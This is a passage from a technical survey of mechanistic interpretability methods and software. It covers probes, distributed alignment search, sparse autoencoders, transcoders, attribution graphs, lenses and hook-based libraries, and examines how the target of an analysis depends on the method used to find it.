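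Their method scores each connection separately at each position. It also has to include connections between positions, which exist only inside attention heads. At each token, a head combines that token's query with keys and values from the same token and earlier ones, so the method estimates the effect of replacing each query, key and value. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with an end year later than the start year. The circuits found for this task had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary circuits and were about as faithful.

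When a circuit treats each token position separately, the third token of one sentence may have nothing to do with the third token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore group tokens by role. In sentences about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, though the second is longer. They had a language model define the roles and label the sentences, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. The roles must appear in the same order in every sentence, which rules out more varied text.

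Other work still treats a connection as a single target across all token positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits this way, then recalculated the scores separately for five positions to see whether circuits found on different inputs used their shared connections at different positions. The differences were small. The paper cautions that positive and negative scores can cancel across positions, so its figures can't distinguish a change in which connections a circuit uses from a change in the positions where it uses them.

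## Directions and learned features: targets found by a method

Layers, attention heads and the connections between them come with the network, so a researcher can choose one and then decide what to do with it. Someone who thinks that target and method are always independent in this way needs three premises:

1. A researcher can list the possible targets before choosing a method.
2. Any method works on any target of the form it accepts.
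3. A target is the same object whichever method found it.

All three premises are plausible for neurons. The 528 channels of mixed4d exist before anyone studies them, software can visualize or overwrite any of them, and channel 100 is the same channel in both operations. The premises are less plausible for directions, because nothing in the network indicates which of the infinitely many directions are worth examining.

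### Three features in two neurons

Researchers look for directions mainly because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Suppose neurons A and B have to represent three features, P, Q and R. Three directions in a plane are furthest apart at 120° to one another, for example at 45°, 165° and 285° from A's axis. A feature with strength 1 moves the activations one unit along its direction:

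| Active features | Neuron A | Neuron B | Along P | Along Q | Along R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Q | −0.97 | 0.26 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| R | 0.26 | −0.97 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| P and Q | −0.26 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| P, Q and R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron isolates a feature. An activation of 0.26 on neuron A could come from R at full strength or P at a little over a third. Only Q makes A negative, but A doesn't measure Q reliably, because it rises from −0.97 to −0.26 if P is active too.

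The three feature directions do better. When only one feature is active, each direction gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the others after ReLU. If P and Q are both active, each registers at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out and look the same as an input with no features. This is why superposition suits features that rarely occur together, like the cars and dogs in InceptionV1. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version with five concepts in two neurons, where activating "dog" and "heart" at once may look like "apple".

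### Linear probes

A linear probe finds a direction from labelled examples. It turns an activation vector h into a probability p:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the direction, b is a constant, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimize

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for examples that contain the concept and 0 for the rest. A probe on GPT-2 Small's residual stream adds 769 numbers that the original network doesn't have.

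The examples without the concept also help determine the direction. Suppose a researcher looks for P by comparing examples of P with examples of Q. A simple probe points from the average activation for Q to the average for P, along P − Q. If the comparison examples contain R instead, the probe points along P − R. These two directions are 60° apart, and the direction of P itself lies between them, 30° from each. Yet each probe classifies its own examples perfectly, and a researcher could reasonably label either direction "P".

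### Distributed alignment search

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Distributed alignment search instead looks for a direction that has a particular causal role. It needs a hypothesis, such as that a model completing "John and Mary went to the store" keeps track of which name comes first. The search then works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and on a source input that differs in the hypothesized variable, such as the order of the names.
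2. In the base run, replace the part of the activation that lies along a trial direction v with the corresponding part from the source run.
3. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts for the swapped variable.
4. Adjust v by gradient descent to bring the two closer, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

If h is the base activation, s is the source activation and v has length 1, the replacement is

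h′ = h + (v · s − v · h) v

To find a subspace instead of one direction, the search learns a rotation of the whole activation space, swaps the first few rotated coordinates, and rotates back, while the network's weights stay fixed. A rotation of GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 294,528 adjustable angles.

Optimizing a direction for its effect on the output can produce a misleading result, as a network with three internal values shows:

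a = x

b = 0

c = x

y = 2b + c

Only c carries x to the output, because the output ignores a, and b is zero on every ordinary input. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and v gives equal weight to a and b. The patch raises a + b from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each, so (a, b, c) changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction had carried x. The patch has this effect only because it makes b nonzero. Patching b alone changes nothing, since b is 0 in both runs.

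Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this kind of result an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In a transformer, a and b would be directions inside an MLP, and c would be the residual stream that bypasses it. Their analysis suggests that such a subspace exists in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They also patched only the part of the subspace that later weights don't map to zero, which is much like patching b alone. They report that the effect disappears, and take this as evidence that these subspaces are misleading.

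*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) rejects the label "illusion". It argues that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet the definition of an illusion, and attributes the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation in terms of whole components shouldn't always take precedence over one in terms of subspaces, and they found "illusory" much harder to defend without that precedence.

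In the three-value network, both sides could agree on every number and still disagree about whether setting b to 2 is evidence of how the network works. The direction is useful for controlling the output, but misleading as an explanation of how the network handles ordinary inputs, because b never varies on them. Any method can therefore be run on any target of the right form, as patching can on any direction, but the result may not mean what it would for a whole neuron.

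### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need neither labels nor a hypothesis. The basic version encodes an activation vector h as a long list of feature activations f, then reconstructs h from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimizes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Researchers usually fix the columns at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making f smaller and the columns longer.

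The three-feature example shows why this can work. A dictionary containing P, Q and R reconstructs an activation for P with a single entry at strength 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary of neuron directions, with a positive and a negative entry for each neuron, reconstructs the same activation with 0.71 of A and 0.71 of B, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The penalties for Q and R are also higher with neuron directions, at 1.22λ each.

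But the result depends on the data. If P and Q always occurred together, one entry along P + Q would incur a penalty of λ, whereas separate entries would incur 2λ, so training would favour the combined feature. The penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be. For P alone, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, f is 0.9 instead of 1.

Neuronpedia's feature 21474 in GPT-2 Small comes from a dictionary learned by an autoencoder. The dictionary has more than 21,000 entries, so the autoencoder's encoder and decoder together have at least 33 million weights, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 Small. The first premise fails for such features because a researcher can't list them until someone has trained the autoencoder.

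The feature's direction was always among the infinitely many directions of the residual stream, which could be used to defend the first premise. But so was any random direction, so this fact doesn't give the researcher a usable list of targets. The feature's activation also depends on the encoder's weights and ReLU, which aren't part of GPT-2 Small.

### Do different autoencoders find the same features?

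If training always led to the same dictionary, the features might still be the same whoever found them. Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this hope in two ways in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

A test of completeness called stitching inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features could replace similar ones in the smaller autoencoder, but others improved its reconstructions when added, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information.

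"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features break down further by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE often split features of a large autoencoder into combinations resembling the features of a smaller one. For example, a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

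A larger dictionary adds information that a smaller one lacks, but some of its features combine several simpler ones, so its entries aren't necessarily the smallest units. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for canonical units by other means or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. With the second option, the user decides how fine-grained the target is by choosing the dictionary size, which is a setting of the method.

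*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. "The Einstein feature in layer 9" therefore doesn't fully identify a target unless it also specifies the autoencoder, and two features with the same label may be different targets. If two methods return exactly the same vector, however, they have found the same direction, and the third premise holds.

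### Testing a constructed target afterwards

Researchers can accept all this and still defend constructed targets, because after finding them they can test them by intervening in the original network. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the component along P from an activation for P leaves nothing, while subtracting the component along the probe's direction, P − Q, leaves a remainder half as long as the original. An experiment can therefore show that one direction captures the feature better than another, even though a method constructed both.

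The three-value network passed a patching test because the patch gave b an abnormal value. A good test therefore also checks whether the activations stay within their usual range and whether each part of the direction works by itself. Two different dictionaries may both pass the tests.

Comparing the results with those from an untrained network is also useful, as it was for heatmaps. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, commonly used overall scores often failed to show whether the features came from learned computation. Input text may itself contain features in superposition, and random layers can preserve them.

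### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one location but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features can replace the MLP, which makes it easier to calculate how features in one layer affect those in another.

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and every later one:

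aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ⁻ˡ aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ contains the feature activations, ŷˡ is the reconstructed MLP output, and W_decᵏ⁻ˡ contains the weights from features in layer k to the output in layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimizes the reconstruction error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

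The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call a model whose MLPs have been replaced with a transcoder a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

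To study one prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder missed. If one coordinate of an MLP's output is 10 and the features supply 8, an *error node* supplies the other 2. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values for that prompt. The resulting model gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. In an *attribution graph*, the edge from feature s to feature t has the value

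A = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the first feature's activation and w_st is the total weight of the routes between them. An activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5. The researchers then remove nodes and edges that contribute little, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't show where the missing 2 came from. This was a serious problem when the researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a disguised request to write malware. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

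Freezing attention also means that the graph can't explain why attention heads attend where they do, and adding error nodes doesn't fix this. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not that attention heads attended to it because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

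The graphs also show only active features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answered a question, we may therefore need a feature that is missing from the graph because its activation is zero.

The two models could produce exactly the same output in different ways, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. The researchers usually changed groups of features together and used the layer where the effect was largest, so they describe their validation of individual mechanisms as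 coarse.

One reason for the mismatch is that a cross-layer transcoder can shorten a computation. Suppose a feature in layer 1 activates a copy of itself in layer 2, which activates another in layer 3. The transcoder can use a single layer 1 feature to supply the outputs of all three layers, which reduces the sparsity penalty. The outputs match, but the graph shows one step where the network takes three. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this in a small logical network with a known circuit, and finds preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in language models. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features in layer 1.

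They also found features that were too narrow for the question. They wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all 12, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. They often grouped related features by hand to get a more useful target.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum:

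W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_n

The interpretability company Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, in June 2025. The aim of parameter decomposition is to split a weight matrix W into simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. If the pieces add up exactly to W, using all of them reproduces the original network, so no error node is needed.

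The matrix alone still doesn't determine the pieces. Consider a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two ways to divide it:

| | Rows of the first piece | Rows of the second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Division 2 | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 2) |

For the input (1, 1), the matrix gives (3, 3). In division 1, the first piece gives (3, 3) and the second gives (0, 0), so one piece is enough, while division 2 needs both. For the input (1, 0), the matrix gives (2, 1). Division 2 needs only its first piece for this input, while division 1 needs both. The better division depends on the inputs the network usually receives, so the targets depend on a choice of data even though the final sum contains no new weights.

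Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects different parts of a transformer to need different tools, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He expects parameter decomposition to suit attention, and a method that finds subspaces to suit the residual stream. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already. If he is right, choosing a location will narrow the choice of method, even when software allows every combination.

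### A challenge to superposition

Constructed features would be less necessary if neurons were easier to understand than researchers had thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who worked on *Zoom In*, argued that superposition hadn't caused the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V-shaped contour they share. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

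In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about 7% have two. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, whereas his 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

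Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement, and the two figures come from different models. Random sampling makes the GPT-2 XL figure uncertain by only about four percentage points either way, and the definition of "one main meaning" matters more. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines it too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and plans a technical paper.

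If his figures hold up, researchers will be able to list many useful targets inside MLPs without training anything. But a neuron with one main function may still carry weaker signals for other features, and these could matter when many neurons act together. The audit covers only neurons, so it doesn't list targets for the residual stream.

### Reading activations as words

Some methods describe a whole activation vector without first dividing it into features. Barez and colleagues describe the *logit lens*, which applies a language model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, so a user might see that "cat" has the highest score before the last layer.

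Lenses are good evidence that a method works on any target of the form it accepts. Researchers had built earlier trained lenses for particular components. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) applies one family of lenses to the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, which all have the same width. Each location still needs its own trained lens, though the paper's version has up to 98.4% fewer trainable parameters.

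The *Jacobian lens* works out its directions from the model's own gradients. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token position and later ones. It is averaged over 1,000 prompts to capture what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

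A researcher can therefore list these targets by token before examining a new prompt, but the list depends on the method and the 1,000 prompts. It also omits concepts that need more than one token, unless the researcher extends the method.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions by intervening. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the component along the "Soccer" direction for one along "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

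Some success was expected because they had defined the directions by their effect on output. As a harder test, they checked whether other parts of the same concept's representation would work as well. They split each concept's activation vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when they stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers. The lens directions are thus a useful target for explaining what the model reports, but most of the representation is outside them.

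Other methods use a language model to interpret activations. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes LatentQA, which trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn an activation into text, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to differences between activations. The user doesn't have to choose a direction in advance, but the output depends on what the language model has learned to describe.

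### Reading weights directly

Weights are available as a target before any method runs, and language models have begun to read them too. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports on a 2 November 2026 blog post by Rikiya Takehi, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small network, and it worked out that the network played the video game Pong. They also said Astra had fixed a bug in a small language model by editing its weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on his laptop, could also interpret model weights.

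*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a strict version of this task, in which the reader sees the weights only as text and can't run the network. It compares the task to reading a program. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gave Claude the middle of a four-layer model that predicts text one character at a time. Claude could analyse the weights with Python but couldn't run any layer. Claude had to work out what kind of text the model had learned from and identify the model's induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns such as "Aunt Sally".

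*Weight Oracles* cites research that predicted the performance of trained networks almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98) from simple statistics of their weights, and other research that detected hidden malicious behaviour. A correct answer about a network therefore doesn't prove that the reader has traced its computation. Fazl Barez, who wasn't involved in Takehi's experiments, told Hindustan Times that Astra's ability probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing. The networks Astra examined were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

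## How software libraries implement the separation

To patch an attention head or feed a layer's activations to a sparse autoencoder, a researcher needs software that can access values inside a running model. Most libraries do this with *hooks*, which are points in the model's code where a tool can read or overwrite an activation. The code a researcher attaches to a hook is called a hook function.

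### How a hook works

PyTorch builds a network out of modules, each of which turns an input into an output. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, when a researcher attaches a hook function, the module computes its output as usual and PyTorch then passes that output to the hook function. If the hook function returns a new value, the rest of the network receives that value instead of the original output.

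Suppose one module doubles its input and the next adds 1. An input of 3 becomes 6 and then 7. If a hook function on the first module returns 0, the second module receives 0 and the network outputs 1. The weights don't change, so removing the function restores the original behaviour.

These hooks reach only what enters or leaves a module. A value that a module computes halfway through and never outputs has no hook, and the documentation of graphpatch, another patching library, notes that reaching it this way means rewriting the model's code. TransformerLens, a library for studying transformers, deals with this by adding modules that do nothing. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, each of these "hook points" returns its input unchanged but has a name, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5. (The software counts blocks from 0.)

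### One task in three libraries

The task is to replace the output of attention head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small at the last token of "The Colosseum is in". The replacement is the same head's output at the last token of "The Louvre is in".

TransformerLens gives every activation a standard name:

```python
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)
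name = "blocks.9.attn.hook_z"

_, saved = model.run_with_cache("The Louvre is in")

def replace(z, hook):
    z[:, -1, 6, :] = saved[name][:, -1, 6, :]
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks("The Colosseum is in",
                              fwd_hooks=[(name, replace)])
```

The `hook_z` activation has four dimensions: prompt, token, head and the 64 values that each head computes. The index −1 selects the last token, which avoids having to align two prompts of different lengths. The head's output weights then turn the 64 values into the 768 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. The second line makes the older name `hook_z` available without changing the model's weights.

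The library nnsight gives access to the model's own modules instead:

```python
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
head = slice(6 * 64, 7 * 64)

with model.trace("The Louvre is in"):
    saved = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj.input[:, -1, head].save()

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj.input[:, -1, head] = saved
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
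```

GPT-2 has no separate module for each attention head, as the module tree on Ecosyste.ms shows. Modular's *Multi-head attention* explains that the model joins the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 values and passes it to a module called `c_proj`. Counting from zero, head 6 therefore occupies positions 384 to 447 of that module's input. The user has to know this layout, and another model may arrange its heads differently or use another name for the module.

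According to an earlier guide to nnsight, the library extracts the code inside a `trace` block and runs it in a separate thread. Whenever the code accesses an activation, the thread waits until the model has computed it and a PyTorch hook has delivered it. The code can therefore refer to activations as if they already existed.

The third library, pyvene, asks the user to declare the experiment before running it. This version is pseudocode, and the names in capitals stand for settings that identify the head and the token:

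```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig(representations=[
    pv.RepresentationConfig(
        layer=9,
        component=HEAD_OUTPUT,
        unit=HEAD_AND_TOKEN,
        intervention_type=pv.VanillaIntervention)])

patched = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model)
_, output = patched(base=colosseum, sources=[louvre],
                    unit_locations=HEAD_6_LAST_TOKEN)
```

A "vanilla" intervention copies the value from the source run into the base run. An example in skills.cat's *pyvene interventions* uses the same structure to patch the attention output of each layer in turn.

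### Where each library puts the boundary

In TransformerLens, the pair `(name, replace)` only partly separates the target from the method. The name identifies the location, but the head and token numbers are inside the function, so the user has to edit the method to patch a different head. The library's ready-made patching code separates them better. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py*, this code takes a list of indices, such as layer, position and head, and a function that finds the activation for each. It takes the replacement function and the output measure as separate arguments, so a user can loop over every head without changing the method.

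nnsight has no fixed boundary between target and method. The expression before the equals sign specifies the target, and ordinary Python code specifies the method. This makes unusual experiments easy to write, but another researcher has to read the code to find out what its author changed.

The separation is most explicit in pyvene, where the layer, component, unit and type of intervention are separate fields. Researchers can save these settings in a file and publish it. One configuration on Hugging Face identifies a target as `layer.0.repr.block_output.unit.pos.nunit.1#0`, which means the output of the first block at one token position.

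The intervention in that file rotates the 768 numbers of the block's output and changes only a learned subspace, for which the file gives a size of 128. Because the intervention's settings and trained weights define this subspace, the target's address would look the same if the intervention replaced the whole vector. So pyvene treats a learned subspace as part of the method, whereas someone studying that subspace would call it the target.

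A declared configuration can also depend on one model's code. Another file on Hugging Face specifies its component as `base_model.encoder.layers[-4].mlp.output`, which works only for models whose modules have those names.

### Which mistakes raise an error

Software can check whether two blocks of numbers fit together more easily than whether an experiment makes sense. For the head-patching task, some plausible mistakes have these results:

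| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Assigning 768 values to a head's 64 places | Error |
| Assigning one value to 64 places | PyTorch copies it into all 64 |
| Swapping the head and token indices in TransformerLens | Runs if both indices exist |
| Asking nnsight for layer 2 after layer 5 in the same trace | Error, or the code waits forever |
| Leaving an old TransformerLens hook function attached | The next run includes the old intervention |

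If a researcher ablates a head with a hook function and forgets to remove the function before taking the baseline measurement, both measurements come from the ablated model and the head appears to have no effect. TransformerLens removes hook functions automatically after `run_with_hooks`, but not those a user has added by hand.

A more basic failure can come from combining two examples in nnsight's current documentation. One gives GPT-2 a ten-token prompt about the Eiffel Tower, sets the first block's output to zero at every token, and saves the output of a later block, `h[6]`. The other applies the logit lens, which turns a residual stream vector into a predicted word. Running the lens on the saved output raises no error because that output has the usual shape, 1 × 10 × 768.

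A reader can work out the result without running the code. GPT-2 adds information about words and their positions to the residual stream before the first block. Setting that block's output to zero erases both and leaves ten identical vectors. They stay identical in later blocks, because attention heads average identical values and the MLPs apply the same weights at each position. Apart from rounding, the lens must return the same word at all ten positions, and it would return that word for any other prompt too. A user who looked only at the last position would see an ordinary word and might take it for the model's prediction of the tower's location.

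Matching widths can also be misleading. The input of `c_proj` has 768 numbers, so the logit lens can be applied to it. But those numbers are the values of 12 heads, which the output weights have not yet converted into residual stream coordinates. The lens would treat the 385th number as the 385th coordinate of the stream, but it is the first value of head 6.

### When the same code changes its target

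An update to the software can change which activations a line of code selects. The earlier nnsight guide treated the output of a GPT-2 block as a tuple, a Python list whose first item was the activations. In the documentation for version 0.8.4, which dates from November 2026, the output is the block of activations itself. Consider this line, written for the older form:

```python
model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:, -1] = 0
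```

The line used to set all 768 numbers at the last token to zero. With the newer form, `[0]` selects the first prompt and `[:, -1]` selects the last coordinate at every token. On a ten-token prompt, the line now zeroes ten numbers, one at each token, without raising an error. Using `[:, -1, :]`, which was equivalent before, would have raised an error because the tensor selected by `[0]` now has only two dimensions.

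TransformerLens made a similar change. Its earlier versions adjusted a model's weights on loading to make them easier to analyse. The new loader, announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the adjustments. The choice affects direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds to a word's score. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that the original weights produce "different (wrong) attributions".

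One reason is the model's final normalization step, which multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by a learned number. Suppose a head adds 2 to each of two coordinates, the learned multipliers are 1 and 3, and the output weights for "Rome" are 1 and −1. Ignoring the rest of the normalization, the head contributes 2 − 6 = −4 to the score for "Rome". Using the output weights alone would give 2 − 2 = 0, which would wrongly suggest that the head had no effect. The older loader combined the multipliers with the output weights, so multiplying the head's output by the combined weights gave −4.

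A standard name can refer to different values in different models. In compatibility mode, `blocks.{i}.hook_attn_in` normally reads the residual stream before normalization, but in models such as OLMo 2 it reads the stream after attention. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also gives two meanings for `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out`, listing it once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention module's output. Only the residual stream would include what earlier layers had added.

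Automatic tests catch some of these problems. The nnterp package, which adds standard names to nnsight, checks each model when it loads to confirm that the renaming worked and the activations have the expected shapes. TransformerLens compares each adapted model's outputs with those of the original. This comparison would miss a name attached to the wrong activation, because a hook point passes its value on unchanged and the outputs would still match.

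### Do libraries favour certain targets?

Mueller and colleagues argued in 2024 that a library can lead researchers to study the targets it makes easy to reach. They thought TransformerLens encouraged work on layers and basis-aligned components by giving them standard names, and NeuroX encouraged work on single neurons. They thought nnsight and Baukit, which expose the model's own structure, made such experiments slightly harder to repeat across models. But they thought these two libraries also made the computation easier to modify, and so suited research on directions. They described pyvene as designed for finding multidimensional subspaces.

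The argument is plausible, but it is based on the design of the libraries and includes no counts of what researchers had studied with each. None of the libraries in the head-patching task prevents work on other targets. In TransformerLens, a hook function that returns `resid + 5 * v` moves the residual stream along any direction `v`, which need not match a neuron. Finding a useful `v` takes more work, and pyvene helps with this by offering interventions with trainable parameters as a built-in option (*pyvene*, 2024).

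Later versions have also reduced the differences between the libraries. When Mueller and colleagues were writing, TransformerLens rewrote each model as a version of one standard transformer, which made new models slow to add. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the model's original code and attaches standard names to it. Larson reports that it supports 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. Keeping the original code brings TransformerLens closer to nnsight's design, and nnterp gives nnsight users the standard names that Mueller and colleagues associated with TransformerLens.

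The graphpatch comparison of libraries describes nnsight as limited to the inputs and outputs of modules, but the current version of nnsight can also reach values inside a module's code through a feature called `.source`. By default, pyvene replaces a whole block output at one position, though it can also learn subspaces.

The bias that Mueller and colleagues described remains mainly in what each library provides ready-made. TransformerLens still has names for heads and layers but not for directions, and even some familiar targets are missing on newer models. For example, DeepSeek V3 compresses its keys and values in a way that can't be split cleanly, so TransformerLens omits the separate hook points for query, key and value inputs. Other models mix different types of block. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* describes functions that list a block's hook points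 and find the blocks that contain a particular component, so users don't have to assume that every block resembles the first.

Specialized tools can restrict the target much more. HeadVis, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, plots each attention head as a point. Users can choose which measurements the axes show, but the points are always heads. One measurement is an induction score, the average attention that a head gives to pairs of tokens where copying would continue a repeated pattern. Tools can also restrict inputs. Captum lets users treat a whole phrase as one input feature, but only certain attribution classes accept this, according to Captum's *Utilities*.

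### Addresses for learned features

A standard name such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` is enough to find an activation, but not a feature that a sparse autoencoder has learned from it. SAELens, a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, therefore asks for more. An example in Smithery's *transformer lens interpretability* loads one like this:

```python
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gpt2-small-res-jb",
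                          "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre")
features = sae.encode(cache["resid_pre", 8])
```

The first name identifies a published collection of autoencoders, and the second identifies the location where this autoencoder learned its features. A complete address for a feature must include the model, the collection, the location and the feature's number.

This code doesn't check that the autoencoder receives activations from the layer it was trained on. If the user typed 3 instead of 8 in the last line, the autoencoder would still return a list of feature activations, because the residual stream is 768 numbers wide in every layer. Those feature activations would be hard to interpret, since the autoencoder learned its features from layer 8. The optional weight adjustments in TransformerLens can cause a subtler mismatch. One of them shifts the activations so that their average is zero,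 which turns (3, 1, 2) into (1, −1, 0). An autoencoder trained on the shifted activations would receive unshifted ones from a model without the adjustment, even though the location has the same name in both cases.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, puts similar information in its URLs. For one set of features in Llama 3.3 70B, the model is `llama3.3-70b-it` and the source is `50-resid-post-gf`. In the source name, `50` is the layer, `resid-post` is the residual stream after that layer, and `gf` labels the autoencoder, which came from Goodfire.

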